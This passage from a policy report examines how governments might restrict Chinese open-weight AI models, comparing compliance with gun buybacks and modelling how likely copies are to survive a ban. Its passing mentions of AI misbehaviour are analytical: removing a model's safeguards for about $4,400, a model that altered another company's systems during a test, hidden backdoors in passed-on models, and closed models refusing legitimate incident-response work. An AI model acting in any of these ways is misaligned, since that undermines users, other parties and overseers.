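DHS has not published how many agencies searched for DeepSeek, how many found it or how many exceptions CISA granted. It is also unclear how much there was to remove. Many federal bodies, including parts of the Commerce Department, had already restricted DeepSeek on their own authority, according to Fidelity's copy of the Reuters report *US Commerce department bureaus ban China's DeepSeek on government devices, sources say*. If few agencies still used DeepSeek openly, nearly all could report compliance without removing anything, and their reports would provide little evidence about hidden copies.

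An earlier DHS order shows that useful reporting could include both a response rate and a rough estimate of how many agencies have the software. In September 2017, the department told civilian agencies to find and remove software from Kaspersky, a Russian antivirus company. Two months later, DHS official Jeanette Manfra told Congress that 96 of 102 agencies had reported back and that about 15% had found the software.

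The Kaspersky search was easier, however, because an antivirus program appears under its own name in a list of installed software, and the 2017 directive explicitly excluded Kaspersky code inside other companies' products. The DeepSeek order covers third-party products, so a report of "none found" would be less convincing. A better report would give the number of AI products each agency uses and the share whose suppliers have named the underlying model.

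New contract terms could make it easier for agencies to learn which base model is in the software they buy. In October 2026 the General Services Administration, which buys goods and services for much of the government, issued an AI purchasing policy that officials can use immediately (Will, 2026, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*). A requirement to name the base model would fit in such a policy. But terms for new contracts would not help an agency identify a model in software it had already bought.

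State and foreign restrictions on DeepSeek have mostly covered official devices. Inside Global Tech's *U.S. Federal and State Governments Moving Quickly to Restrict Use of DeepSeek* (2025) describes early action in Texas, New York and Virginia. Virginia's executive order bars state employees from downloading or using DeepSeek's AI on state-issued devices and bars anyone from using it through state wireless networks. In February 2025, South Korea restricted DeepSeek on government computers, and Australia told its federal departments to remove DeepSeek's products. Neither country appears to have published figures on what its departments found.

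An IT department can enforce much of a device ban by blocking the app and website centrally, so compliance with that part is probably high. But those blocks don't stop people from using a renamed model inside another company's software, so these bans are weak evidence for how well the American order will work.

### The removal of Huawei and ZTE equipment

The United States has also spent years removing equipment made by the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE from its telephone and internet networks. In 2020 Congress created a programme to reimburse small carriers for replacing it and provided $1.9 billion, but carriers asked for about $5.6 billion. In July 2022 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which runs the programme, approved 126 applications with costs of $4.98 billion, an average of about $40 million each. The FCC could initially pay only about 40% of the approved costs.

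A lack of money slowed the work. In May 2024, just over four years after Congress created the programme, the FCC said that nearly 40% of participating companies could not finish without more funding. Congress authorised the missing $3.08 billion that December. Like owners in the Australian and New Zealand gun buybacks, the carriers had bought their equipment lawfully and the state offered to compensate them. The carriers had much less opportunity than gun owners to ignore the rule, because they were licensed companies with equipment on known towers, but many still could not comply until the government paid.

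The carriers at least knew which Huawei equipment they had to replace. A radio on a tower has a manufacturer's label and a serial number, and the carrier has an invoice for it. An inspector can visit the site before and after the work. Each additional radio also has to be bought, whereas an employee can spread a model through an agency by copying a folder.

Replacing the equipment was much harder than finding it because carriers had to order new radios, hire crews to climb towers and keep their customers connected during the change. Federal law treats some hardware more leniently for similar reasons. A forthcoming ban on buying products with certain Chinese semiconductors does not require agencies to remove chips from equipment they already have, according to the Federal Register's *Federal Acquisition Regulation Prohibition on Certain Semiconductor Products and Services* (2026). Agencies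 may also keep buying spare parts for equipment acquired before December 23, 2027. The DeepSeek order allows this kind of grandfathering only through individual exceptions.

Replacing a model can be as simple as directing a program to a different one and running some tests. Agencies can also buy capable American models. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, a US government assessment, found that DeepSeek's models lagged behind American ones in performance, cost and security. The cost comparison may no longer hold, because DeepSeek released a cheaper model after the assessment, in April 2026.

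Replacing a model takes longer when an agency has trained it on its own records or built many other programs around it, but the work still requires no tower climbs or equipment deliveries. An agency that knows where its DeepSeek models are could probably replace most of them within weeks or months, far faster than the carriers replaced their radios. But an agency that relies on suppliers with poor records may never find all of its DeepSeek models.

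## Powers and proposals to restrict a released model across a whole market

In early December 2026, private companies and individuals in the United States could still lawfully keep, share and run Chinese open-weight models. The DeepSeek order applies only to civilian agencies and their contractors, and Congress had passed nothing broader. Since August 2026, the European Commission has had a wider power to demand the withdrawal or recall of a general-purpose model across the European Union. But it is unclear what a recall would require of people who already have the weights.

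### Why export rules leave out published weights

US export rules control what leaves the country and what foreigners inside it receive. They are suited to restricting an American developer that keeps its weights secret, but not an American who downloads a Chinese model, because the download is an import.

The rules also generally exempt software and technology that anyone can obtain and pass on freely. Although a licence requirement can stop a company from sending a secret file to Beijing, people there can still download the same file if it is on a public page.

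In 2024 the Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, NTIA, considered whether to restrict published weights. NTIA's *Restrict the Availability of Model Weights For Dual-Use Foundation Models* lists options including a ban on wide distribution, export controls, licences for companies that receive weights, and staged release to progressively larger groups. NTIA thought restrictions might make biological weapons harder to develop, but expected them to hamper safety research, push investment abroad, and achieve little if other countries kept publishing weights. It recommended monitoring the risks instead, but monitoring may reveal a danger only after release, when all of these options are much less useful.

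The Biden administration's first export controls on weights, issued in January 2025, covered only certain closed models. *The Open Weight Paradox*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, points out that the controls excluded any model whose weights were public. They also exempted closed models less capable than the best open one. The Commerce Department never enforced the controls. It announced in May 2025 that it would drop them, and formally did so in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a November rule mainly about chips and rented computing.

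The department can still issue orders about individual models, as it did with Anthropic in June 2026. That order worked because Anthropic could switch off its own servers. Khawam argues that once a developer publishes the weights, export controls can help only at the right "chokepoints", places where users still depend on something a government can control.

### What an Entity List entry would change

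Much of the American debate in 2026 concerned the Entity List, the Commerce Department's list of foreign organisations that need a licence to receive American goods and technology. Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026) quotes entries from November that require a licence "for all items subject to the EAR", the export regulations. Officials refuse applications by default. A committee from the Commerce, State, Defense and Energy departments, and sometimes the Treasury, decides whom to list.

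If the department listed a model developer, American companies would need a licence to sell it advanced chips or give it unpublished software. This could make the developer's next model slower or more expensive to train. But the listing would not restrict what Americans receive from the company, so anyone who already had the weights could keep, run and modify them, and Hugging Face could go on hosting them.

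Commerce has already tried this with Zhipu (also known as Z.ai), a Chinese developer it listed in January 2025. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) reports that Hugging Face used a Zhipu model in July 2026 to investigate a break-in to its own systems, after two closed Anthropic models refused much of the work because it resembled hacking. Hugging Face used a compressed version of the Zhipu model published by Nvidia. Two prominent American companies were therefore openly working with a listed developer's model a year and a half after the listing.

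The listing did not stop Zhipu from improving its models either. The House Homeland Security Committee reports that an American developer tested Zhipu's newest open-weight model in September 2026 and found that it could build complete cyberattack tools on its own. The developer rated it about as capable as Mythos Preview, an American model judged too dangerous for general release five months earlier. The listing may have slowed Zhipu's progress, but nobody can measure by how much.

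Financial sanctions would go further. In October 2026 the Treasury used a 2022 law against intellectual property theft to freeze the US assets of a Chinese venture capital fund and ban almost all transactions with the fund (Mr. Sanctions' *October 19, 2026* (2026)). The same measure against a model developer would stop Americans from paying for its hosted service or a commercial licence. It would probably not affect someone who downloads a free copy from a third party, since that person has no obvious transaction with the developer.

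The nearest American precedent for a market-wide ban on software people already had is the Commerce Department's 2024 action against Kaspersky. The department barred Kaspersky from selling its programs to anyone in the United States and, from that September, from updating the copies Americans already had. Customers could lawfully keep using the software, but they had a strong reason to replace it, because an antivirus program without updates soon stops recognising new threats. A similar ban would put less pressure on users of open-weight models, because saved weights keep working without updates.

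### The First Amendment objection

A ban on publishing or sharing weights would also face a constitutional challenge. The Abundance Institute, a think tank, told NTIA that people who publish weights have a protected free speech interest because weights, like compiled software, communicate information to a computer. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, noted that US courts have repeatedly treated source code as expressive.

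One of the main precedents is *Bernstein v. United States*, from the 1990s, in which a mathematician wanted to publish encryption code without an export licence. An appeals court sided with him in 1999 but withdrew its opinion to rehear the case. The government then relaxed its rules, and the court never issued a final ruling. The dispute over the Liberator gun files raised a similar issue, which the 2018 settlement also left open.

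Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor, argued in 2024 that there is no general First Amendment right to distribute model weights. Programmers read source code to understand one another's ideas, but nobody can read billions of numbers that way, which is one reason to treat weights differently. However, researchers study weights to learn how a model works, and they need access to them to check one another's findings.

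Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers the question unsettled and recommends that any licensing system include free-speech protections regardless. In 1965 the Supreme Court held that a film censor must decide quickly and that a court must be able to review the decision promptly. A licensing office for models could provide the same protections, although they would do little good if the developer had already published the weights.

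The objection is strongest against a ban on publication, probably weaker against a ban on selling access to a running model, and weakest against rules on what the government buys. Separately, emergency economic powers do not allow the president to restrict imports of "informational materials". Federal judges relied on that exception in 2020 when they blocked restrictions on TikTok. No court has decided whether the exception covers model weights.

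### Senator Hawley's bill

In January 2025, days after DeepSeek's success caused American technology shares to fall sharply, Senator Josh Hawley proposed a much broader restriction, a bill that would ban trade in AI technology with China, joint research between the two countries, and American investment in Chinese AI development. His office's *Hawley Introduces Legislation to Decouple American AI Development from Communist China* presents the bill as a way to cut China off from American ingenuity.

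The U.S. Senate's *Decoupling America's Artificial Intelligence Capabilities from China Act of 2025* (2025) would ban imports from China of any technology or intellectual property that "could be used to contribute to" AI capabilities, starting 180 days after the bill became law. The definition includes hard drives and memory chips as well as software, so the ban could affect a large part of the electronics trade.

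The bill's penalties come from export-control law. 404 Media's *Senator Hawley Proposes Jail Time for People Who Download DeepSeek* reports that someone who knowingly downloaded a Chinese model could face up to 20 years in prison, a fine of up to $1 million, or both. By comparison, the maximum prison sentence is five years for possessing a banned rifle in New Zealand and for possessing a model made to generate child abuse images in Britain.

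The bill sets separate penalties for research with Chinese universities, companies or government bodies. An American organisation could face a fine of up to $100 million and an individual up to $1 million, and both would lose their federal grants and contracts. The bill would also make the offence grounds for deporting non-citizens. Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights group, called the bill "a broad attack on the very idea of scientific dialogue" with China about AI.

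Despite these penalties, the bill would not make it an offence to possess or run a Chinese model. Someone who downloaded DeepSeek-R1 before the import ban began could keep using it. The bill also does not specify whether downloading a copy from an American server counts as importing it, even though many Americans get Chinese models this way.

The 180-day delay would give everyone time to save copies, so the rush could be far larger than the one among Massachusetts gun buyers. There could well be more copies in the United States when the ban began than when Congress passed it.

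### The debate after Kimi K3

Interest in a ban revived in July 2026, when Moonshot announced Kimi K3. *Reported US Push Against Chinese AI Reflects Anxiety* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, relays a July 20 Axios report that the Trump administration was showing signs of moving to ban the most advanced Chinese models.

According to MacCarthy, some administration officials suggested they were about to impose export controls and other restrictions on Chinese open-weight models. The restrictions would be partly in retaliation for alleged distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a more capable one. American developers accused Chinese companies of using this method to copy their closed models. Nvidia and the newly formed Little Tech Association led an industry campaign against these restrictions.

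The campaign appears to have succeeded. MacCarthy writes that the administration's voluntary safety reviews of advanced models apparently exclude all open-weight models, whether Chinese or American. Zhou (2026), in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*, reports that by mid-October Commerce had not put any developer on the Entity List over distillation.

Meanwhile, American developers had begun to defend their models against copying. Anthropic told customers in October that it had banned tens of thousands of accounts and reduced by 90% to 99% the amount of its models' reasoning that others could extract. Zhou notes that David Sacks, a prominent adviser to Donald Trump on AI, suggested that such defences could make government action less urgent. They also suit the problem better than a ban on released models, which would come after the copying. Chinese developers would lose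 some influence and future customers under a ban, but they earn nothing directly from most free downloads.

### The House chairmen's report

On November 20, 2026, the Republican chairmen of two House committees published the results of a seven-month investigation into American companies' use of Chinese models. The House Select Committee on China's *China is Trying to Get U.S. Companies Addicted to Chinese AI Models* (2026) reports that the committees concluded there was no American alternative at a comparable price and level of performance.

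The report provides more detail on business use than earlier sources. Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) summarises what the committees learned from three companies:

| Company | How it used Chinese models | What would make use hard to trace or replace |
|---|---|---|
| Airbnb | A customised Qwen model helps with about 80,000 customer interactions a day, and another summarises about 250,000 support cases and calls a day | The models run on US servers, and Airbnb had no contract with a Chinese developer |
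| Anysphere | It built Composer 2, the main model in its coding tool Cursor, on a Moonshot model | The public learned of this only after an independent developer identified the base model |
| DoorDash | It had approved and put into significant use 25 families of Chinese models | Replacing a model built into a larger system could take up to six months |

The committees do not appear to have accused any of the three of breaking the law. They found that Chinese models are widely used in the American economy but hard to track, because companies can download them without dealing with the developer. According to the report, Chinese models made up 41% of downloads over the past year from the leading platform for open models. Like other estimates of the Chinese share, this figure depends heavily on the period covered and which models analysts count.

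The House Homeland Security Committee compares the models to Huawei's network equipment and warns that renamed copies are harder to trace than that equipment. The models may be easier to replace, since DoorDash told the committees that it could move most of its uses to another model almost immediately.

Smalley (2026), in *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, summarises the report's 12 recommendations. The chairmen want an American programme to develop open-weight models, and regular government testing of Chinese ones. They would bar Chinese models from federal contract work and from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure, such as the power grid. Unlike the DeepSeek order, the infrastructure ban would cover private companies that do no business with the government. Neither Smalley nor Bot Mutiny mentions a recommendation to ban all commercial use or to make people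 delete their copies.

The chairmen also recommend an "AI bill of materials", which lists the models and other components inside a product, and a standard for recording where a model came from. These would have helped in Anysphere's case, because the company knew which model it had started from and only had to disclose it. A supplier with poor records, like the subcontractor in the LetterBrief example, might still record the wrong information.

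The security findings support stronger action than the chairmen propose. The report estimates that removing most of the safeguards from Zhipu's newest model cost about $4,400 and reduced the share of harmful requests it refused from 95% to between 3% and 6%. The report also describes attacks on several large South Korean financial institutions in the autumn of 2026, in which the attacker reportedly used a Chinese hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model. South Korea had restricted DeepSeek on government computers the year before, but restricting a model's use by agencies or banks does not stop attackers from using it.

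### What Congress had enacted by early December

Several other proposals were before Congress. The China FIREWALL Act, which two House members introduced on October 1, would ban federal agencies from using models from "foreign entities of concern" and from buying software built on them. The Senate's draft of the annual defence bill would order the Defense Department to stop using models from ten Chinese developers, including DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Zhipu.

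The Senate draft defines derivative models more clearly than the DeepSeek order does. According to Zhou, it covers models "substantially derived" from a restricted one through further training, merging, compression or distillation. A model trained from scratch on text generated by DeepSeek would probably count, but its status under the DeepSeek order is unclear. It is also unclear how much of a merged model must come from a restricted one for it to be "substantially derived" under the Senate draft.

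The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026) describes a bill that would promote American open-weight models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, but would leave companies free to choose between them.

| Measure | Whom it would bind | Status in early December 2026 | Effect on existing private copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek order | Civilian agencies and their contractors | In force | None outside federal work |
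| Hawley's bill | Anyone importing Chinese AI technology | Not enacted | None |
| China FIREWALL Act | Federal agencies and their software suppliers | Not enacted | None |
| Defence bill, section 1651 | Defense Department | Not enacted | None |
| House report | Federal contractors and critical infrastructure | Recommendations only | Owners of critical infrastructure would have to stop some uses |
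| EU AI Act, Article 93 | Developers of general-purpose models | In force | Unclear |

Bills that Congress does not pass before its term ends on January 3, 2027 will lapse, and their supporters will have to reintroduce them. None of the American measures in the table would require an ordinary private owner to delete a model.

### The European Union's power to recall a model

The EU's AI Act gives the European Commission authority over general-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks and be built into other companies' products. Under Article 93, the Commission may ask a provider, usually the developer, to meet its obligations under the Act or to reduce a serious risk. It may also ask the provider to restrict the model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. Before making any of these requests, the Commission can hold talks in which the provider offers binding commitments.

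The Act calls these measures requests, but a provider that ignores one can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission gained the power to enforce these rules on August 2, 2026. Providers of models released before August 2025, such as DeepSeek-R1, have until August 2027 to comply with the Act's obligations.

The Act defines withdrawal and recall for AI systems, meaning finished products, but not for the models inside them. Withdrawal means preventing a product in the supply chain from reaching the market. Recall means getting a product back from its users, taking it out of service or disabling it. A developer can do all of this for a closed model by switching off access, but not for weights others have downloaded.

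A recall of published weights might require the developer to delete its own pages, ask hosting platforms to remove other copies, warn known business customers and offer a safer replacement. The developer could do everything the Commission asked and most copies could still remain in use, much as Stable Diffusion 1.5 stayed in use after Runway deleted its page. The Commission does not appear to have recalled an open-weight model so far, so nobody knows how much it would demand.

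A recall would also miss most derivatives. The Commission's 2025 guidelines generally treat someone who modifies a model as a new provider only if the modification used more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. Very few of the 100,000 Qwen derivatives on Hugging Face are likely to meet that threshold. A request to Alibaba would not bind the people who made the rest, and the Commission could not send most of them a separate request because they would not count as providers.

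National authorities can separately order companies that sell or use finished AI systems that present a risk to fix, withdraw or recall them. They could therefore remove a chatbot built on a dangerous model from the European market even if the model's weights remained available. To do this, an authority would have to find the product and know which model it contains.

Fines are also a weaker threat to a developer with no office, staff or paying customers in Europe. The Act requires most foreign providers to appoint a representative in the EU, but it exempts providers of open-source models unless the models are powerful enough to pose what the Act calls systemic risk. The Commission may therefore have nobody in Europe to contact about many smaller models.

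### Arguments over a wider ban

Opponents of a ban mostly argue that it would hurt lawful users. In December 2026 the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, urged Congress to preserve access to open-weight models because they lower the cost of AI in many industries (Dille (2026), in *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models*). The House investigation similarly found that companies chose Chinese models because they were cheap, adaptable and good.

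The Brookings commentary adds that open-weight models can run inside a car or drone without the delay of contacting a distant server. It compares a ban to the high American tariffs on Chinese electric cars, which it blames for higher prices and less innovation in the United States while Chinese manufacturers gained ground elsewhere. The comparison is useful for estimating economic costs but is little help in predicting compliance, because customs officers can stop a car at a port, while a model can enter the country within minutes over an ordinary internet connection.

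Brookings also writes that supporters of restrictions offer little or no evidence of a threat to national security. The House report has since provided some, particularly on Zhipu's cyber capabilities. That evidence is stronger support for the claim that the models are dangerous than for the claim that an American ban would help, because an attacker abroad could ignore the ban.

Others doubt that the available legal tools would work. An article in Just Security argues that export controls on open models would be porous and would disrupt innovation, and that the government should instead decide how each model may be released according to its risks. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) also recommends abandoning export controls that fail to achieve their aims, and turning to the companies that provide access to models. Khawam agrees that developers lose control of a model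 once they publish it, but he thinks export controls are still worth using at the right points.

MacCarthy opposes a general ban on open-weight models but thinks the campaign against one went too far when it also won them an exemption from safety reviews. His example is Meta's Muse Spark 1.1, a closed model that altered another company's systems during a test. Meta planned to publish the weights of the next version, and MacCarthy sees no reason why publishing them should exempt that version from the same testing. He accepts that users can remove safeguards from open-weight models but notes that people can also get around those of closed models.

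A review of Muse Spark 1.2 before publication would avoid the problem of retroactive compliance, because Meta would still hold the only copies. But a Chinese developer could publish a model without seeking US approval. MacCarthy therefore proposes requiring models to pass a safety review before they can enter the American market, which he thinks would also give the United States more influence in its talks with China.

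That influence may be limited at present. Airbnb and DoorDash told the House committees that they had paid Chinese developers nothing, so closing the market would cost the developers little revenue from such companies. This could change, because the House report finds that some new Chinese licences require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements. A developer that depends on American customers would have more to lose from failing a review, but the threat would apply to its future sales, not to the weights it had already released.

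## What changes when copies cost nothing

Surrendering a rifle leaves one fewer in the country, but anyone who still has a model's weights can replace a deleted copy for free. A compliance rate that would be good for a gun buyback could therefore leave a released model as easy to get as before. The same rate could still reduce use of the model, especially if running it requires hardware that few people own.

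### Guns and files in one table

The table compares the main cases. Costs are in the money of the time, without adjustment for inflation.

| Case | Estimated stock | Compliance rate | Payment | Earlier register | Cost per item | Illegal or unregulated market |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australia, 1996–97 | 0.8–1.5 million guns | 40–80%, probably 60–75% | Market price | Some states | A$570 | Four of five models at least four times the shop price |
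| Britain, handguns, 1997 | 200,000 or fewer | 81% or more | Yes | Yes | £600 | Recorded handgun crime higher by 2000–01 |
| New Zealand, 2019 | 55,000–240,000 guns | 26–112%; 67% of recorded military-style guns | Up to 95% of list price | Military-style guns only | NZ$2,500 | No price data |
| Canada, 2020 ban | 136,000–155,000 guns (official targets) | 44–51% declared; number collected unpublished | From 2026 for individuals | Some models | C$1,800 budgeted, before administration | No data on the banned types |
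| New York, 2013–14 | 1 million guns | 4% registered | None | None for most rifles | Unpublished | Not measured |
| Connecticut, 2013 | 115,000–372,000 guns | 14–44% registered | None | Background checks on buyers | Unpublished | Not measured |
| US bump stocks, 2019 | 280,000–520,000 | 0.1–0.2% surrendered; unknown share destroyed | None | None | Unpublished | Not measured |
| Liberator gun files, 2013 | Over 100,000 downloads | Unknown | None | None | Unknown | Free copies elsewhere within a day |
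| British film-site blocks, 2014 | 53 sites | No duty to delete; visits down 88% | None | None | Unknown | Same films on other sites |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5, 2024 | Unknown | Unknown | None | None | Unknown | Free copy on the same platform within weeks |
| DeepSeek order, 2026 | Unknown | Unpublished | None | None | Unpublished | Private use still legal |

The British cost comes from Reuter and Mouzos, who report about £90 million in compensation and £8 million in administration for 162,000 handguns.

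The best-supported high compliance rates are for Britain, the Australian state of Victoria and New Zealand's recorded military-style guns. In all three, the government paid owners and already had records of them, so we can't tell from these cases whether payment or records mattered more. The lowest rates are from American rules that offered no money, although those rates don't count owners who altered or destroyed what they had.

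For the files, the stock is mostly unknown, so nobody can calculate a compliance rate.

### The chance that a copy survives

Suppose a government bans 100,000 rifles and owners surrender 60% of them. The other 40,000 may still do harm, but they cannot multiply. Police can also reduce their number over time through seizures and further amnesties.

Now suppose 10,000 people each hold one copy of a model, and each deletes it with probability *c*, whatever the others do. Every copy disappears only if all 10,000 people comply, which has a probability of *c* multiplied by itself 10,000 times. The chance that at least one copy survives is therefore:

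1 − *c*^10,000

| Chance that each holder deletes (*c*) | Average number of surviving copies | Chance that at least one survives |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 4,000 | Practically 100% |
| 99% | 100 | Practically 100% |
| 99.9% | 10 | 99.995% |
| 99.99% | 1 | 63% |
| 99.993% | 0.7 | 50% |
| 99.999% | 0.1 | 10% |

If 10,000 people hold the model, an even chance of eliminating every copy requires about 99.993% compliance, or roughly one refusal for every 14,400 holders. No firearm programme in the table came close to that. With only 100 holders, the same chance would require 99.3% compliance, which is still well above the rates for guns. If even one copy survives, its holder can upload it and the other 9,999 people can download it again.

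The formula assumes that holders decide independently, which is rarely true. If one company held all 10,000 copies and a single manager had a 99.9% chance of deleting them, the chance that any copy survived would be only 0.1%. The same average compliance can mean almost any chance of survival, depending on how closely holders' decisions are linked.

It also assumes that all holders are equally likely to comply. Suppose instead that 9,990 people are certain to delete the model and ten are certain to keep it. Average compliance is still 99.9%, but the model is certain to survive. This is probably closer to what would happen with a popular model, since some people save files because they expect a ban, as Civitai's users did. Backups also make full deletion harder, because a person can delete the main copy in good faith and forget another on an old drive.

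Holders abroad make elimination even harder. If everyone in the country complies but five people abroad have copies, and each independently has a 50% chance of deleting theirs, the chance that at least one copy survives is 1 − 0.5^5, or about 97%. If even one foreign holder is certain to keep the file, the model survives regardless of domestic compliance.

Popular models have far more than five foreign holders. According to SemiAnalysis, an AI research firm, the weights of Zhipu's GLM-5 are on both Hugging Face and ModelScope. The Decoder's *Chinese AI lab Zhipu releases GLM-5 under MIT license* reports that the model also runs on chips from Huawei and other Chinese manufacturers. People in China can therefore use it without American hardware.

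### The effect on use

A rule can reduce use without eliminating any copies. The size of the reduction depends on how much of the use takes place at firms the government can reach, how much of that use stops, and how much of the stopped use moves elsewhere:

fall in use = share within reach × share stopped × (1 − share that moves)

Suppose firms that the restriction can reach host 90% of a model's use. If 95% of that use stops, total use falls by 85.5%. If a tenth of the stopped use then moves to a foreign provider or a private computer, total use falls by about 77% instead. These inputs are illustrative, not estimates for any real model, and the table shows how much the result changes with them.

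| Share within reach | Share of that use stopped | Share of stopped use that moves | Fall in total use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 95% | None | 85.5% |
| 90% | 95% | 10% | 77% |
| 90% | 95% | 50% | 43% |
| 30% | 95% | 10% | 26% |

The last row might fit a small model that most people run on their own computers. Existing data do not show what share of use a restriction could reach, because download counts do not record where a model runs and OpenRouter's traffic data exclude companies that run a model themselves.

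The result also depends on what counts as displacement. Someone who switches to a lightly altered copy of the banned model is still using it. Switching to an unrelated legal model complies with the ban, but it does not reduce risk if the new model is equally dangerous. If the ban is meant to reduce risk, it would make sense to count that switch as displacement too.

### Black-market prices

A gun ban can raise the price of guns even for people who ignore it. University at Albany's *Street Value* (2018) describes a study of Boston's underground gun market, based on interviews within gang networks and traces of more than 2,000 handguns that police had recovered. Most illegal handguns sold for about twice the legal price. Many were older guns first sold in New Hampshire, Maine or southern states, so buyers were paying partly to have a gun brought in from a state with looser laws.

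Australian prices seem to include a larger premium. The Australian Crime Commission's *Question No. 89* (2013), a written answer to the Senate, gives A$15,000 as a possible price for a "clean" Glock-style pistol. The Commission adds that prices vary widely with a gun's type, age and portability, and declines to identify a trend. The Boston and Australian figures cover different weapons and years. Like the earlier New South Wales prices, they do not show how much of the premium a ban caused.

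Buyers of illegal guns face obstacles besides price. For *Thin markets and thick networks*, Wade, Loeffler and Brunson (2026) interviewed 92 people involved in buying or passing on illegal guns in Brooklyn and the Bronx. Few sales take place, and sellers prefer to deal with relatives, friends and people known to be discreet. A buyer without those connections may pay more, wait longer or fail to get a gun at all. But the market continues despite strict laws and heavy policing, because people with the right connections can still buy.

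Selling guns abroad by mail requires another gun and another parcel for every sale, and customs officers might open the parcel. The Australian Institute of Criminology's *Illicit firearms and other weapons on darknet markets* (2021) describes a group in the US state of Georgia that mailed more than 70 guns abroad at marked-up prices, including some to Australia hidden inside electronic equipment.

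A banned model would probably not sell at a similar premium. A person who gives away a copy still has the original, and each recipient can become another supplier, so competition should push the price towards zero. Downloaders also have less need to trust their supplier than gun buyers, who cannot easily check a weapon or its history. A downloader can confirm that nobody has altered a file by comparing its hash with the one the developer published.

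This check does not work for altered copies, which have no official hash. Casper and colleagues warn that when a model passes between many people, any of them can add harmful behaviour, including a hidden backdoor. Users looking for a version without safeguards would therefore have to trust whoever made it. That might deter a cautious company, but probably not someone who can test the file on a separate computer.

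### The hardware that large models need

Computing power, unlike the file, is scarce and expensive. AMD (2026), which makes AI chips, ran Moonshot's Kimi K3 on eight of its MI355X graphics processors (GPUs), each with 288 gibibytes of memory. The model has 2.78 trillion parameters, and its weights take up 1.56 terabytes. It uses only about 103 billion parameters to process each token (a word or part of a word), but it uses different ones for different tokens, so all the weights have to stay in memory.

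Running the model on other companies' chips is not much easier. A Hugging Face user puts the minimum at eight of Nvidia's B300 GPUs or sixteen of its B200s. Either set-up can run the model but may not serve many customers. Moonshot recommends at least 64 processors for commercial use, according to Northflank, a cloud company.

Few individuals own such a machine, but they can rent one. Spheron, a GPU rental company, advertises enough memory for a four-bit version of Kimi K3 from $41.76 an hour. That is about $1,000 a day, or $366,000 for a year of continuous use. The annual cost would matter to a business, but someone with one harmful task might need only a weekend, at about $2,000. But the rental company would have a payment record and could refuse the customer.

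Some users are trying to avoid expensive GPUs. The Hugging Face forum post *Hosting 3T-Class MoEs (Kimi K3) on Recycled Hardware* proposes keeping most of the model in the ordinary memory of an older server instead of buying a cluster for more than $100,000. Such a machine would presumably run the model much more slowly, which would be a serious drawback for a company with thousands of customers but perhaps not for one user who is willing to wait.

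Small models weaken the hardware barrier further. In August 2025 Epoch AI, a research group, found that a gaming GPU priced under $2,500 could run models that matched the best available 6 to 12 months earlier. It cautioned that the real gap may be longer, because developers of small models are more likely to tune them for particular tests.

The barrier may also fall for today's larger models. In *The Desktop Frontier*, Osman (2026) forecast that one gaming GPU would run a model as capable as Zhipu's GLM 5.2 in about 18 months. This is one speaker's prediction, but it fits Epoch AI's finding. A restriction that relies on hardware being expensive may therefore work well at first and then weaken, even if enforcement stays the same.

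Storing a model is much easier than running it. Kimi K3 fits on a two-terabyte drive and takes about three and a half hours to download over a one-gigabit connection. People who cannot run it today can keep it until hardware becomes cheaper.

### Searching for weights

Weights are also much harder to find than guns. A model with eight billion parameters, compressed to four bits per parameter, takes up about four gigabytes and fits on a phone. Its owner can rename the file, encrypt it or store it on a server abroad. Police can recognise a rifle on sight, but to find weights on a laptop they have to unlock it and know what to look for.

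In practice the difference may be smaller, because police seldom search homes for banned guns either. Most people who keep a banned gun or model at home and tell nobody would probably escape detection.

Once investigators have a model file, technical methods can help them trace its origin. Casper and colleagues describe research that reconstructs a model's ancestry from its weights alone, and statistical tests of whether two models share an origin. Some developers could also build an identifying watermark into the weights, though it is difficult to make one that is both hard to notice and hard to remove. Investigators could use these methods to prove that a seized model derives from a banned one, but not to work out whose computer to seize.

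### How quickly models become outdated

Guns remain useful for decades. The oldest one that Australian investigators have traced was a working revolver made in 1888. Reuter and Mouzos calculate that annual imports from 1988 to 1997 equalled 1% to 2% of the guns in Australia, so replacing the whole stock at that rate would take at least 50 years.

Open-weight models lose their appeal much faster than firearms. According to Epoch AI data, Moonshot released Kimi K2 Thinking in November 2025, K2.5 in January 2026 and K2.6 in April. Kimi K3 followed in July. Canada took more than five and a half years to invite individual gun owners to claim compensation. At Moonshot's pace, a developer would release about 20 new models in that time.

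The best open-weight models were on average four months behind the best closed ones in the first part of 2026, by the same group's measure. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an October 2025 estimate of about three months. Companies that want the strongest model therefore have a reason to keep switching. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) write in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that nobody did economically valuable work with DeepSeek-R1, which drew wide attention in January 2025, whereas Kimi K3 and GLM 5.3 can do many commercial coding tasks. Their claim about R1 is surely exaggerated, given how many people adapted it, but few companies would lose much today if they had to give up R1.

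Rapid replacement makes compliance easier because users of an old model may soon abandon it anyway, but it also makes the effect of a ban easy to overstate. A regulator that bans a model just before its successor appears could see use fall by half and claim credit for a decline that would have happened without the ban. To measure the ban's effect, the regulator would have to compare the model with similar unrestricted models.

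A model's age is less reassuring when the concern is misuse. Weights do not wear out, so a model that can write a convincing fraudulent letter now will still be able to in ten years. Stable Diffusion 1.5 still had millions of monthly downloads when it was several generations old. An old cyberattack tool may become less effective as defenders fix the weaknesses it exploits, but an old image generator can still produce abusive pictures even if newer models outperform it.

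### Average use and the most dangerous users

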